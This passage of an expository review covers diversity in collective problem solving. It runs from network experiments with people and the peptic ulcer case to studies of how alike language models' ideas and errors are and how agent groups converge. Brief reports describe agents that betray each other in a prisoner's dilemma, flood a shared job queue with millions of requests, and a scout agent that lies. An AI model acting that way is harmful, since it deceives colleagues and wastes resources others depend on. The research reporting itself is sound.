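People's willingness to explore seems to matter at least as much. Mason and Watts attributed their result to how individuals chose between exploring and using what they knew. Only 54% of the players' guesses after the first round landed close to a neighbour's previous guess, by He and colleagues' measurements. In the last round, players were still about 10 squares apart on average, down from 43 in the first. Many players didn't act on news of a good spot, so the tighter networks benefited from spreading it quickly while keeping some variety. In the two experiments where full connection did harm, most people adopted a leading solution almost at once.

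*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found the same dependence in simulations. Well-connected networks did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts, and poorly connected networks did better when members copied whoever had the highest score.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. Fully connected groups led at the start in the remedy and modelling tasks, so an experimenter who stopped early, or averaged over a short game, could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

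Less contact therefore seems most useful when people copy the leader faithfully, can't easily jump to something different, and have enough time to recover from a slow start. This explanation fits all four experiments, but it was devised after the fact, and none of them varied all three conditions.

### The ulcer story and the dispute about it

These groups searched for about an hour, under rules someone else wrote. As an example of a real scientific community that reached consensus too early, philosophers usually cite peptic ulcer research, where a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause.

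The American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria, but he used a stain unsuited to spiral bacteria. For about three decades, researchers concentrated on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. This spiral bacterium turned out to be the major cause of ulcers, and the discovery won them a Nobel Prize.

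According to Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, many histories divide the research into periods before and after Palmer's study. In these histories, researchers before Palmer investigated acid and bacteria in parallel, and neither hypothesis had suffered a severe refutation. Zollman used this version of events to motivate his models, and blamed "the widespread acceptance of Palmer's result" for the loss of diversity. On this reading, somebody might have found the bacterium much earlier if Palmer's result had spread more slowly or if a few more doctors had held on to the bacterial hypothesis.

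Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined whether researchers were still pursuing diverse hypotheses before Palmer's paper. They used computer analysis of the English-language literature on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade, and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If so, Palmer's study at most removed what little support remained for it.

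They suggest several other reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Edward Rosenow, its best-known advocate, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the infected sites. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results, and by 1940 critics had flatly rejected the theory. Meanwhile, treatments aimed at acid seemed to work. Surgeons could relieve ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also came to think that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality. Researchers kept seeing bacteria in stomachs, before and after Palmer, but thought the bacteria were there by chance or as a consequence of the ulcer.

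The new history has limits. A count of published work can't show how many doctors privately took bacteria seriously, and Palmer's study may still have discouraged people from reviving the idea. But the new history makes his error less puzzling than the older version does. Two researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had already warned that the stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper, so the information needed to question his result was in print. The error is less surprising if hardly anyone was interested in bacteria by then.

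The case still looks like premature consensus, since the field gave up on bacteria before the evidence could settle the matter, but it calls for a different remedy. Slower communication would not have helped much if there was little bacterial research left to protect. The bacterial approach had run out of promising leads, and its rival worked well enough that looking elsewhere no longer seemed urgent. In landscape models, cutting the vagus nerve would be something like a local optimum. It would have been more useful to pay somebody to keep looking for bacteria with a different stain.

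Singer and Garzino Demo still use the older version of the case in their argument for diverse teams of AI agents. Their advice to keep dissenters at work still holds under the revised account, but the case no longer supports their further claim that tightly connected communities amplify early signals. Radomski and colleagues also argue that other historical examples of harm from fast communication may be hard to find. If so, the Zollman effect has support from models but not from any well-documented case in the history of science.

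### What publication records add

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined whether biomedical research communities with less variety generally do worse, which a single case can't show. From 3,363 papers, they collected 51,292 claims that a certain drug or chemical affects a certain gene. They checked these claims against a large set of automated experiments that measured the effects of many compounds on many genes.

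Claims from a single paper agreed with these experiments 19% more often than chance, and claims from several papers agreed 45.5% more often than chance (95% confidence interval 22% to 74%). Repeated findings are therefore more trustworthy in general. But among the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those from centralized communities, where many of the papers shared authors and used similar methods, replicated less often than those from independent teams with more varied methods.

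These researchers weren't randomly assigned to communities, so the correlation can't show that centralization caused the unreliable claims. A topic that needs rare equipment or expertise might attract a small circle of connected researchers and also produce less stable results. The automated experiments can also be wrong, and a claim that is true for one kind of cell may be false for another.

If the relationship is causal, however, agreement among copies would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers, because ten copies that agree on a finding are more like ten papers from one laboratory than ten papers from independent laboratories.

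In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, measured by how different the papers' contents were. It was also associated with 22% less engagement among scientists, measured by how much papers that built on the same work cited each other.

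AI may account for little of the individual advantages, because ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt new tools sooner. The 4.63% narrowing is small but harder to dismiss. Still, papers that share any tool are likely to resemble each other more than papers in general do, so a narrower range among AI papers doesn't prove that science as a whole has narrowed. Much of the research also dates from years when AI was mainly used to analyse data and people still chose the questions.

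Still, in the network models convergence results from too much contact, so they would not predict less variety together with less engagement. Hao and colleagues suggest instead that AI draws scientists toward areas that already have plenty of data. Researchers can evidently converge without much communication if their tools all work best in the same areas. Removing links between copies of an AI would not change this, because the copies would still have the same strengths.

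### What copies would bring to the same tasks

The benefits of separation in these experiments depended on people arriving with different habits and hunches. In three of Derex and Boyd's twelve divided groups, all three pairs followed the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met. That is the rate expected by chance, because three pairs that each flip a coin to choose between two lines will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. If the pairs were copies that each had a 90% chance of choosing line A, they would all choose the same line 73% of the time, so keeping them apart would usually not help.

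He and colleagues ran a test on a map like Mason and Watts's, with all 16 players being copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can run. Without special instructions, the copies chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses, so 16 players usually learned no more from the first round than one would have. Adding one sentence that told them to make their first guess at random raised the average score by 9.4 points. The choice among the eight networks changed the average by less than 3 points.

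The copies also imitated each other more than people do. Between 77% and 86% of their later guesses were close to a neighbour's previous one, compared with 54% for people, and they ended up only 2 or 3 squares apart. Their copying was also less discriminating, since how often a player copied was less closely related to its score than among people. When first guesses were random, the tighter networks still did slightly better over the whole game, as they had for people, but the difference had disappeared by the last round. Without random first guesses, the network made no measurable difference. These results come from one model with one basic prompt, and a stronger model might realise that its colleagues would also think of the centre.

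Copying a leader too early should also harm copies of an AI model, and may harm them more than it harms people. Working separately helps the copies only if a designer gives them the differences that people already have. A sentence about random starting points can be enough, at least when the possible starting points are squares on a map.

Stubbornness is harder to build into copies of an AI model. Warren and Marshall took the bacteria seriously when their colleagues believed healthy stomachs were sterile. A designer can instruct a copy to persist with an unpopular hypothesis, but only after somebody has thought of it. A copy trained on the literature of the time might well have decided that the bacteria were there by accident, as most of the doctors who saw them did.

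## Measurements of how alike the ideas and errors of language models are

An early measurement suggested that copies of a model have little variety in their ideas even before they read each other's results. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model produce 4,000 research ideas, and only 200 of them, about 5%, were not duplicates. Someone who reviews ideas one at a time can't see this repetition. Si and colleagues also recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing the source, and the reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

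The 5% figure is weaker evidence about small groups than it seems, because the share of duplicates grows with the number of ideas. Suppose a model chose at random from exactly 200 equally likely ideas. After 4,000 attempts it would have proposed all 200, which gives the same 5%, but its first ten attempts would contain 9.8 different ideas on average. Ten copies of such a model, each proposing one idea, would therefore hardly overlap. They would overlap heavily only if the model strongly favoured some ideas. Later studies provide more evidence about such preferences, but they mostly measure how similar the answers are or count the different ones, so they don't update the 5% figure directly.

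### Twenty-five AI models and seventy-three scientists

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked both people and AI models what distinguishes academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from papers that don't. Contributors saw a list of 13 features, such as whether a paper appeared in a social science journal and the estimated share of women among its authors. For each kind of inequality, they picked the five features they expected to be the best predictors and said whether each made a paper more or less likely to discuss it. They also picked three pairs of features, out of 78 possible pairs, whose combination they thought would matter, and wrote a theory to explain their choices.

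Thirteen professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 widely used AI models took part in the survey. Each model answered once, in its own conversation. Copies of one model would presumably be more alike than these 25 different models.

The correct answers came from a machine-learning analysis of tens of thousands of papers. For single features, a contributor's score is the number of correct picks minus the number of picks with the right feature but the wrong direction, all divided by five. A perfect answer scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. Li and colleagues also scored each group's combined prediction, the average of its members' predictions.

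| Prediction task | Average person | Average AI | 73 people combined | 25 AIs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average AI matched or beat the average person on the first three tasks. Two professors and another AI model also rated the AI theories higher, without knowing who had written each one. But the AI theories were two to three times as long as the human ones. The AI rater gave higher marks to longer theories and to those with more causal steps, although neither feature was associated with more accurate predictions. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of quality than the prediction scores.

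The human work was more varied as a collection than the AI work. People's predictions were 86% more diverse on average, and their written theories were about 2.2 times as far apart on a measure of difference in meaning. A clustering program put 92% to 100% of the AI theories into a single dense group, compared with 10% to 32% of the human theories.

This variety made people more useful to each other. Li and colleagues suggest that each additional model may contribute less independent information than each additional person, because the models have learned from largely the same texts. They offer this only as a possible explanation, but their published averages allow a rough estimate of the difference. If the members of a group score *a* on average, and *S* is the average similarity between two members' predictions, then a group of *k* members should score about

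*a* / √(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*S*)

This formula follows from how the study scores predictions and closely reproduces the combined scores in the table. For single features on race, *S* was 0.489 among people and 0.757 among the AI models. A second person should therefore raise the score from 0.411 to about 0.476, while a second AI should raise it from 0.416 to about 0.444. Two people do about as well as all 25 AI models combined, and adding more equally similar models would not raise the score above 0.478. For single features on gender, about five people are needed to match the 25 models.

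However, variety did not make up for a lack of skill. For pairs of features on race, the average AI scored higher than the combined predictions of all 73 people. For pairs on gender, neither group did better than chance, and combining the predictions didn't help. Variety also can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the strongest predictors of whether it discussed racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it and predicted its direction correctly. Most people and most AI models seem to have assumed that gender matters for papers about gender and race for papers about race.

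Li and colleagues then showed the people and the AI models the answer key and invited them to revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did. People changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse, but how much a model changed its theory had no clear relation to how wrong it had been. An agent that revises just as heavily when it was right would be a poor choice for continuing work on an unpopular approach. Li and colleagues speculate that the models simply wrote a new answer to a longer prompt, so they may not have been weighing evidence at all. After everyone had seen the same evidence, the human theories moved about 12% closer together, while the AI theories stayed about as close as they had been.

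The study covers one project in one field. Its answer key records correlations, and a theory can be valuable without predicting them. The survey also supplied the list of features, so nobody had to think of a new one. That format may have suited the AI models and hidden differences in how well people and models come up with ideas.

### A favourite answer and a long tail

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity among models, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen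 models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. In the paper's main example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most of their answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but such answers usually concern different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas, and finds that 20% to 32% of these pairs still exceed 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. This does not explain all of it, because pairs of answers in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that express different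 ideas. Neither paper has a matched set of human answers, so neither can show that models are more repetitive than people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In a set of answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and a long tail of rarer ones, rather than the two clusters that the original paper described. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested.

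This correction is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that models produce unusual ideas without special training. But a small group of copies could easily miss them. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. If each of ten copies had an 85% chance of choosing the river, all ten would choose it about 20% of the time, and on average only one or two would choose anything else. Many of the rarer metaphors also came from answers that offered several. Of the 37 metaphors in the collection, 26 never appeared as an answer's only choice. A research agent that lists several approaches and then pursues the first would leave such ideas unexplored.

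Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid the difficulty with similarity scores by counting valid answers that differ in content. Their framework starts from the set of all valid answers to a question, or a usable stand-in such as a Wikipedia list, and asks how much of that set a model covers. It separates two quantities:

- Accessible diversity is the number of different valid answers that appear when someone repeats the ordinary question.
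- Latent diversity is the number that appear when each new request lists the earlier answers and rules them out.

Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions, including chemist, composer and physicist. Ten answers to the same request contained between 1.9 and 4 different names on average, depending on the model. All 100 of Llama 4's short articles about a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. The models could produce many more names than they usually gave. Gemini 3 produced an average of 88 valid names over 100 rounds that excluded earlier answers, but its accessible diversity was often only a few percent of that number.

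Asking for someone "well-known" makes the most famous name a likely answer, so this test probably exaggerates the problem for research. The second test is closer to research, because models had to prove nine mathematical statements that have several known proofs. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models in Kirsten and colleagues' example gave Euclid's classical proof in all ten attempts. A verifier would accept all of these proofs without showing that the models had tried only one approach.

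Agents that act in a shared environment show the same tendency. Anthropic found several examples. In one, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. When asked to write short fiction with no guidance on the subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do well if they cooperate but can gain by betraying each other, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate quickly flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

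The queue case shows that identical choices can do harm even when each would be reasonable if nobody else made it. But Anthropic chose these cases as examples and doesn't report how often agents in the same situation made different choices. It expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, but still expects agents in the same situation to be much more alike than people would be.

### What ten checkers are worth

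Models with similar ideas waste effort, and if they also make similar errors, a wrong result can look well tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that err independently will choose the same one a third of the time when both are wrong. The study finds that errors are correlated, substantially more so between models that are individually accurate and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

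The measure leaves some doubt about why models make the same mistakes. It treats all wrong answers as alike, but some are closer to the truth, and stronger models may choose them for that reason. Models developed independently could therefore make the same mistake. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on one model to check another, because the second model will miss a shared mistake either way.

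A simple calculation shows how much shared errors reduce the number of flaws that a group of checkers catches. Suppose that each of ten checkers misses 20% of the flaws in a set of research results. All ten miss some of the same flaws, and they miss the others independently.

| Share of each checker's misses that lie in the common blind spot | Chance that all ten miss a flaw | Independent checkers that would do as well |
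|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| A tenth | 2% | 2.4 |
| Half | 10% | 1.4 |
| All | 20% | 1 |

Even if the checkers share only a tenth of their misses, three independent checkers would do better than all ten. Adding more copies can't help, because a hundred copies would all miss the same shared errors. Approval from ten copies is therefore much weaker evidence than approval from ten independent checkers. The shares in the table are invented, and nobody can work out the true share for copies of a current model from the multiple-choice results. But the calculation shows that a small overlap is enough to remove most of the benefit of using more checkers.

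### Remedies that change the prompt or the model

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a model's outputs more varied but, on this evidence, one of the least effective. Kirsten and colleagues set Gemini 3's temperature to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found little difference in how many people it named. In one pair of stories about a chemist, a higher temperature changed the title and the prose, but both stories were about Antoine Lavoisier. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards the least likely continuations to keep the text coherent. The share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%.

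Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity at all, so its failure doesn't show that every remedy short of retraining will fail. They quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that solutions "are needed at the model training level". Another version of that paper treats training as one part of a broader solution. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that changing the prompt reliably raised diversity, but they measured diversity with embeddings, so some of the increase could come from changes in wording.

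The test with professions provides the clearest evidence for changing the prompt. Kirsten and colleagues collected ten answers per request in four ways and counted the different valid names across all 36 requests.

| How the ten answers were obtained | Names from one model, on average | Names from all ten models together |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same question | 54 | 227 |
| Listing earlier answers as forbidden | 130 | 275 |
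| Asking for a different person in the same conversation | 136 | 511 |
| Asking for ten answers at once | 107 | 345 |

Every kind of request for alternatives roughly doubled the number of names from a single model or more than doubled it. Such requests take little effort, and a shared list of claimed approaches could have the same effect on copies that choose one after another. The copies won't always avoid the approaches on the list, though. Across 100 rounds with forbidden names, 22% added no new name, mostly because the model repeated a forbidden one. Weaker models also ran out of good answers, and 71% of the names from the small Qwen 2.5 model were invalid. A research team that keeps asking for different approaches may likewise get new but useless ones.

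The table also shows that forbidding earlier names gave each model many more names but only slightly increased the total for all ten models, because the models tended to work down the same list of famous people. Their choices differed more from one another when they were asked for someone different in an ordinary conversation. A laboratory that runs several models might therefore need one shared list of exclusions, since separate lists could lead the models to the same second and third choices.

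Kirsten and colleagues tested these prompts only on the names of people, so their effect on proofs or research plans is unknown. They didn't test personas, and the AI models in the theory-building study all received the same instructions. A persona may well change an agent's vocabulary more than its choice of approach, and an embedding would count the change in vocabulary as diversity. The case for different contexts rests mainly on Anthropic's expectation, since the agents in its examples started from similar contexts. Copies that have read different papers or run different experiments will plausibly propose different things, but somebody has to arrange for their reading and experiments to differ. A laboratory that already knows which approaches it wants to try can assign them directly.

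Li and colleagues propose rewarding contributors for accurate predictions and for theories whose meaning is far from the group's average. The reward for accuracy should discourage nonsense, but agents could still earn the reward for difference by using unusual wording. Li and colleagues haven't tested the scheme. They also predict that a team of several people and one strong AI might do better than a team of one person and many AIs. This prediction fits their results but is also untested.

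Using different model families is the most expensive remedy, but it is the one that could reduce shared errors. Different families can approach the same problem differently. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for a proof of Fermat's little theorem, a standard result about prime numbers, the two Gemini models consistently used induction and the two GPT models preferred an approach based on Euler's theorem. In the first row of the table, ten models together named about four times as many people as one model did, although they gave ten times as many answers. But the 25 models in the theory-building study were still much more alike than the scientists, so buying access to more models may not add variety in proportion to the number of brands.

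In the example of the ten checkers, suppose half of each checker's misses lie in its model's blind spot, and a laboratory replaces five of the ten copies with copies of a model from a second family. The chance that all ten checkers miss a flaw falls from 10% to 1% if the two models' blind spots are independent, but only to about 5% if half of each blind spot is common to both. The finding that accurate models share more errors suggests that such overlap may become more typical as models improve. A weaker model from a different developer could then be a more useful checker than another strong one, provided that its mistakes are different enough to make up for their greater number.

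## Experiments in which language models exchange opinions and ideas

Copies of a model tend to favour the same ideas before they communicate. Conversation could reduce this overlap, because an agent that has seen a colleague's idea can propose a different one, or increase it, because the agent may just agree. Several groups of researchers have tested this on tasks where nobody tells the agents during the conversation who is right.

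### Research proposals written by groups

The task closest to research comes from *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Small groups of agents discussed a topic in AI research, such as robotics or reinforcement learning, and then each group wrote one research proposal. Each of the 20 topics was given to 50 groups, which had no contact with each other. In most of the experiments, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V3.

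The main measure of variety is the Vendi score. It starts from the similarity between every pair of proposals, calculated from embeddings. These similarities form a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, and if λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by *n*, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of identical proposals scores 1, and *n* proposals with nothing in common score *n*. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the score matched their judgments 87% of the time, so it ranks sets reasonably well. But it isn't a count of ideas, because fifty proposals in which every pair had a similarity of 0.8 would score only 3.5, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas are often that similar.

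Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of group.

| Group | Variety, all topics pooled | Variety within one topic | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

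Chen and colleagues emphasise the pooled scores, on which the students rank first. But those scores include differences between the 20 topics the experimenters assigned. Variety within a topic should matter more for a laboratory with one open problem, and on that measure the senior researchers without roles rank first. Even that ranking is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper implies a score of 1.66 for them.

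The groups of experts from different fields came last on both measures, although a designer might well choose such a group to get variety. Their neuroscience proposals kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, probably because every group had the same set of roles and so the same topics to combine. Giving each group a different set of roles might work better.

The groups with a leader show how agreement can arise from politeness. In about 61% of their sessions, collaborators opened a turn with a phrase such as "Building on", while someone opened with disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one session, the leader asked one collaborator to discuss brain imaging and the other to discuss its limitations and ethics, and nobody proposed another direction. A student agent in another group asked how anyone could check a causal model when the true causes are unknown, a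 question nobody had raised. However, the students wrote about three and a half times as much per session as the collaborators, so they had more opportunity to bring up new topics.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to hierarchy rather than expertise. In a test where all agents spoke as equals, those with senior titles produced slightly more variety than those with junior ones. This supports their explanation for the groups with a leader, but the experts from different fields produced the least variety even though they had no leader.

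#### Larger groups and hidden drafts

Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide these scores by the number of agents, which gives a fall from 1.03 to 0.47, and conclude that extra agents add less and less. The division makes little sense. The score measures how varied the proposals from fifty separate groups are, and each group wrote one proposal whatever its size, so there is no reason to expect the score to rise in proportion to the number of agents. The result does show that larger groups didn't make the proposals more alike.

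The evidence on communication is also less clear than the paper's conclusion, which recommends keeping agents independent at first. One way to do this is blind writing, in which each agent writes down its ideas before reading anyone else's. An experiment in the appendix compared it with a discussion in which every agent always saw everything. For three copies of DeepSeek-V3 in the role of senior researchers, blind writing lowered variety from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop on all 20 topics. For student roles, it made almost no difference. GPT-5.1's variety was also lower with blind writing (2.53) than with full visibility (2.82), but both scores were higher than in the paper's standard discussion format (1.66).

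Blind writing helps people because they arrive with different ideas that a dominant speaker might suppress. Copies of a model that write blind may all produce the model's most likely idea, which then looks like a consensus. In an open discussion, the second agent can avoid the obvious idea if the first has already proposed it. This explanation is a guess, and the difference may not be reliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, variety was 0.3 to 0.5 higher at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 than at the usual 0.7. A lower temperature should reduce variety if it has any effect, so something else may have differed between the batches. This unexplained gap is about as large as the effect of blind writing.

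Mixing models had a larger effect. Student groups made up of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 within a topic, compared with 2.75 for groups of DeepSeek-V3 alone, and scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics. A smaller test on five topics found no gain for student groups. The gain in the larger test is in tension with the paper's claim that variety is lost because of how agents interact rather than the models themselves.

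Writing a proposal is part of research, but nobody carried out these proposals. DeepSeek-V3 also scored their quality, though it had written them itself. A varied set of proposals may therefore contain more good ideas or just more bad ones.

### Long conversations with no new information

A population of research agents might talk for weeks, much longer than the few rounds of a group discussion. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no task, roles or topic. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped drifting from its starting point. On average, the cosine distance between the embedding of the first ten rounds and that of the last 500 was only 0.19. Discussions among people on Reddit,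 matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

A conversation could level off on this measure without narrowing, if it kept visiting new subjects at a steady distance from its starting point. Kong and colleagues therefore also measured the variety of meanings within stretches of equal length. This variety fell only slightly over time.

They tried 13 kinds of remedy, including personas, larger groups, mixed models, a memory that favours less repetitive material, and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably made the conversations range more widely. Raising the temperature of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 0 to 2 multiplied its vocabulary by 36 but reduced the distance its conversations travelled from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be diverse made separate conversations differ from each other, but mostly because each degenerated into a different kind of nonsense.

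These failures are discouraging, but most of the tests had only three conversations per model and setting, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in the same way. Contact between agents may therefore not cause the levelling off, in which case cutting links between them would not help.

The experiment resembles research in one respect, since agents on a shared message board may spend much of their time replying to each other. But it leaves out experiments with surprising results, which are the part of research that most often forces people to change the subject. Kong and colleagues say they didn't test whether such groups can make discoveries. A message board should probably carry new results and new reading as well as discussion.

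### How a population settles on one of two words

A population can also lose variety when each agent talks to only one other at a time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game, which works as follows:

1. Two agents meet at random, and each picks one of two words.
2. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
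3. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and uses them to choose next time.

Neither word is correct, and no one asks the population as a whole to agree. It nearly always does.

Running thousands of agents through millions of meetings would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated the meetings instead. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. For each of four models, they measured how likely it was to choose each word given each memory, and used these probabilities in the simulation. The results closely matched those from running the models directly.

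The population's choice often differed from what a single agent would choose. Sometimes a slight preference became a strong one, and sometimes agents with no preference almost always ended up on the same word. A few populations settled on the word that single agents liked less. Llama 3.1, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" when it had no memories, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome depends on how agents respond to mismatches as well as on their first choices. If a model starts with A 60% of the time but gives up A after a mismatch more readily than it gives up B, a population of its copies can easily end up on B.

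Group size had a large effect. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in the following share of runs:

| Agents in the group | Runs that ended on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A few early coincidences can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the model's steady tendency prevails. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with ten copies could therefore suggest that the outcome varies when a thousand copies would always make the same choice.

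The figures also suggest that splitting agents into small separate groups can preserve variety, even when all the agents are copies. One group of a hundred agents settles on a single word, and it is the less favoured word in only about 2% of runs. If the same hundred agents worked in ten separate groups of ten, the chance that each word survived in at least one group would be 1 − 0.72¹⁰ − 0.28¹⁰, or about 96%. This requires each group's outcome to depend partly on chance, which has little effect in groups of a hundred.

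For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents whose memories change, and the second counts agents who arrive at memory *k*. For some pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable. A large population that starts with empty memories always reaches the favoured word, but if it had somehow agreed on the other one, it would stay there. By the same logic, a laboratory might get a lasting effect from deciding where its copies begin.

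Populations of agents don't always reach agreement. Large populations of Llama agents never agreed on either "old" or "young". Flint and colleagues also cite work in which agents that could see the whole population's choices failed to agree once the population passed a certain size.

The naming game differs greatly from research because its agents gain by matching each other, whereas researchers are supposed to gain by being right, and because no evidence ever favours one word over another. It is more like how a field adopts a benchmark, a standard data set or a name for a concept. Such choices can shape research for years, and often nobody has shown that the alternatives were worse.

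### Facts that only one member knows

Even when evidence exists, a group can ignore it. Anthropic tested this with hidden profiles, a puzzle from research on human groups. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three reasons for A and one for B, although the group together has four for B. The group will choose B only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

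Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each model, in which groups of four agents discussed a hiring, investment or property decision and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the shared facts in these puzzles favor the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

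The models could therefore do the reasoning, but the groups failed to pool the facts. Anthropic doesn't report how the agents would have voted before talking, so we can't tell from the figures whether the discussion helped a little or not at all. The figures suggest that more capable models do better.

This task is artificial because its designers distributed the facts in order to mislead. But copies that run different experiments will also know different things, and a single copy may hold the only result that contradicts a popular approach. The lone agent's nearly perfect score suggests putting all the raw findings in one place and letting an agent read them before it hears anyone's opinion. Agents would then share more evidence than they did in these discussions. The Zollman effect is a reason for sharing less, but it concerns groups whose members already pass on every result to those they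 are linked to.

Listening more readily to lone voices can also make an agent easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that telling agents to trust colleagues more would help with the hidden profiles but hurt here. Asking for the data behind a claim should help with both.

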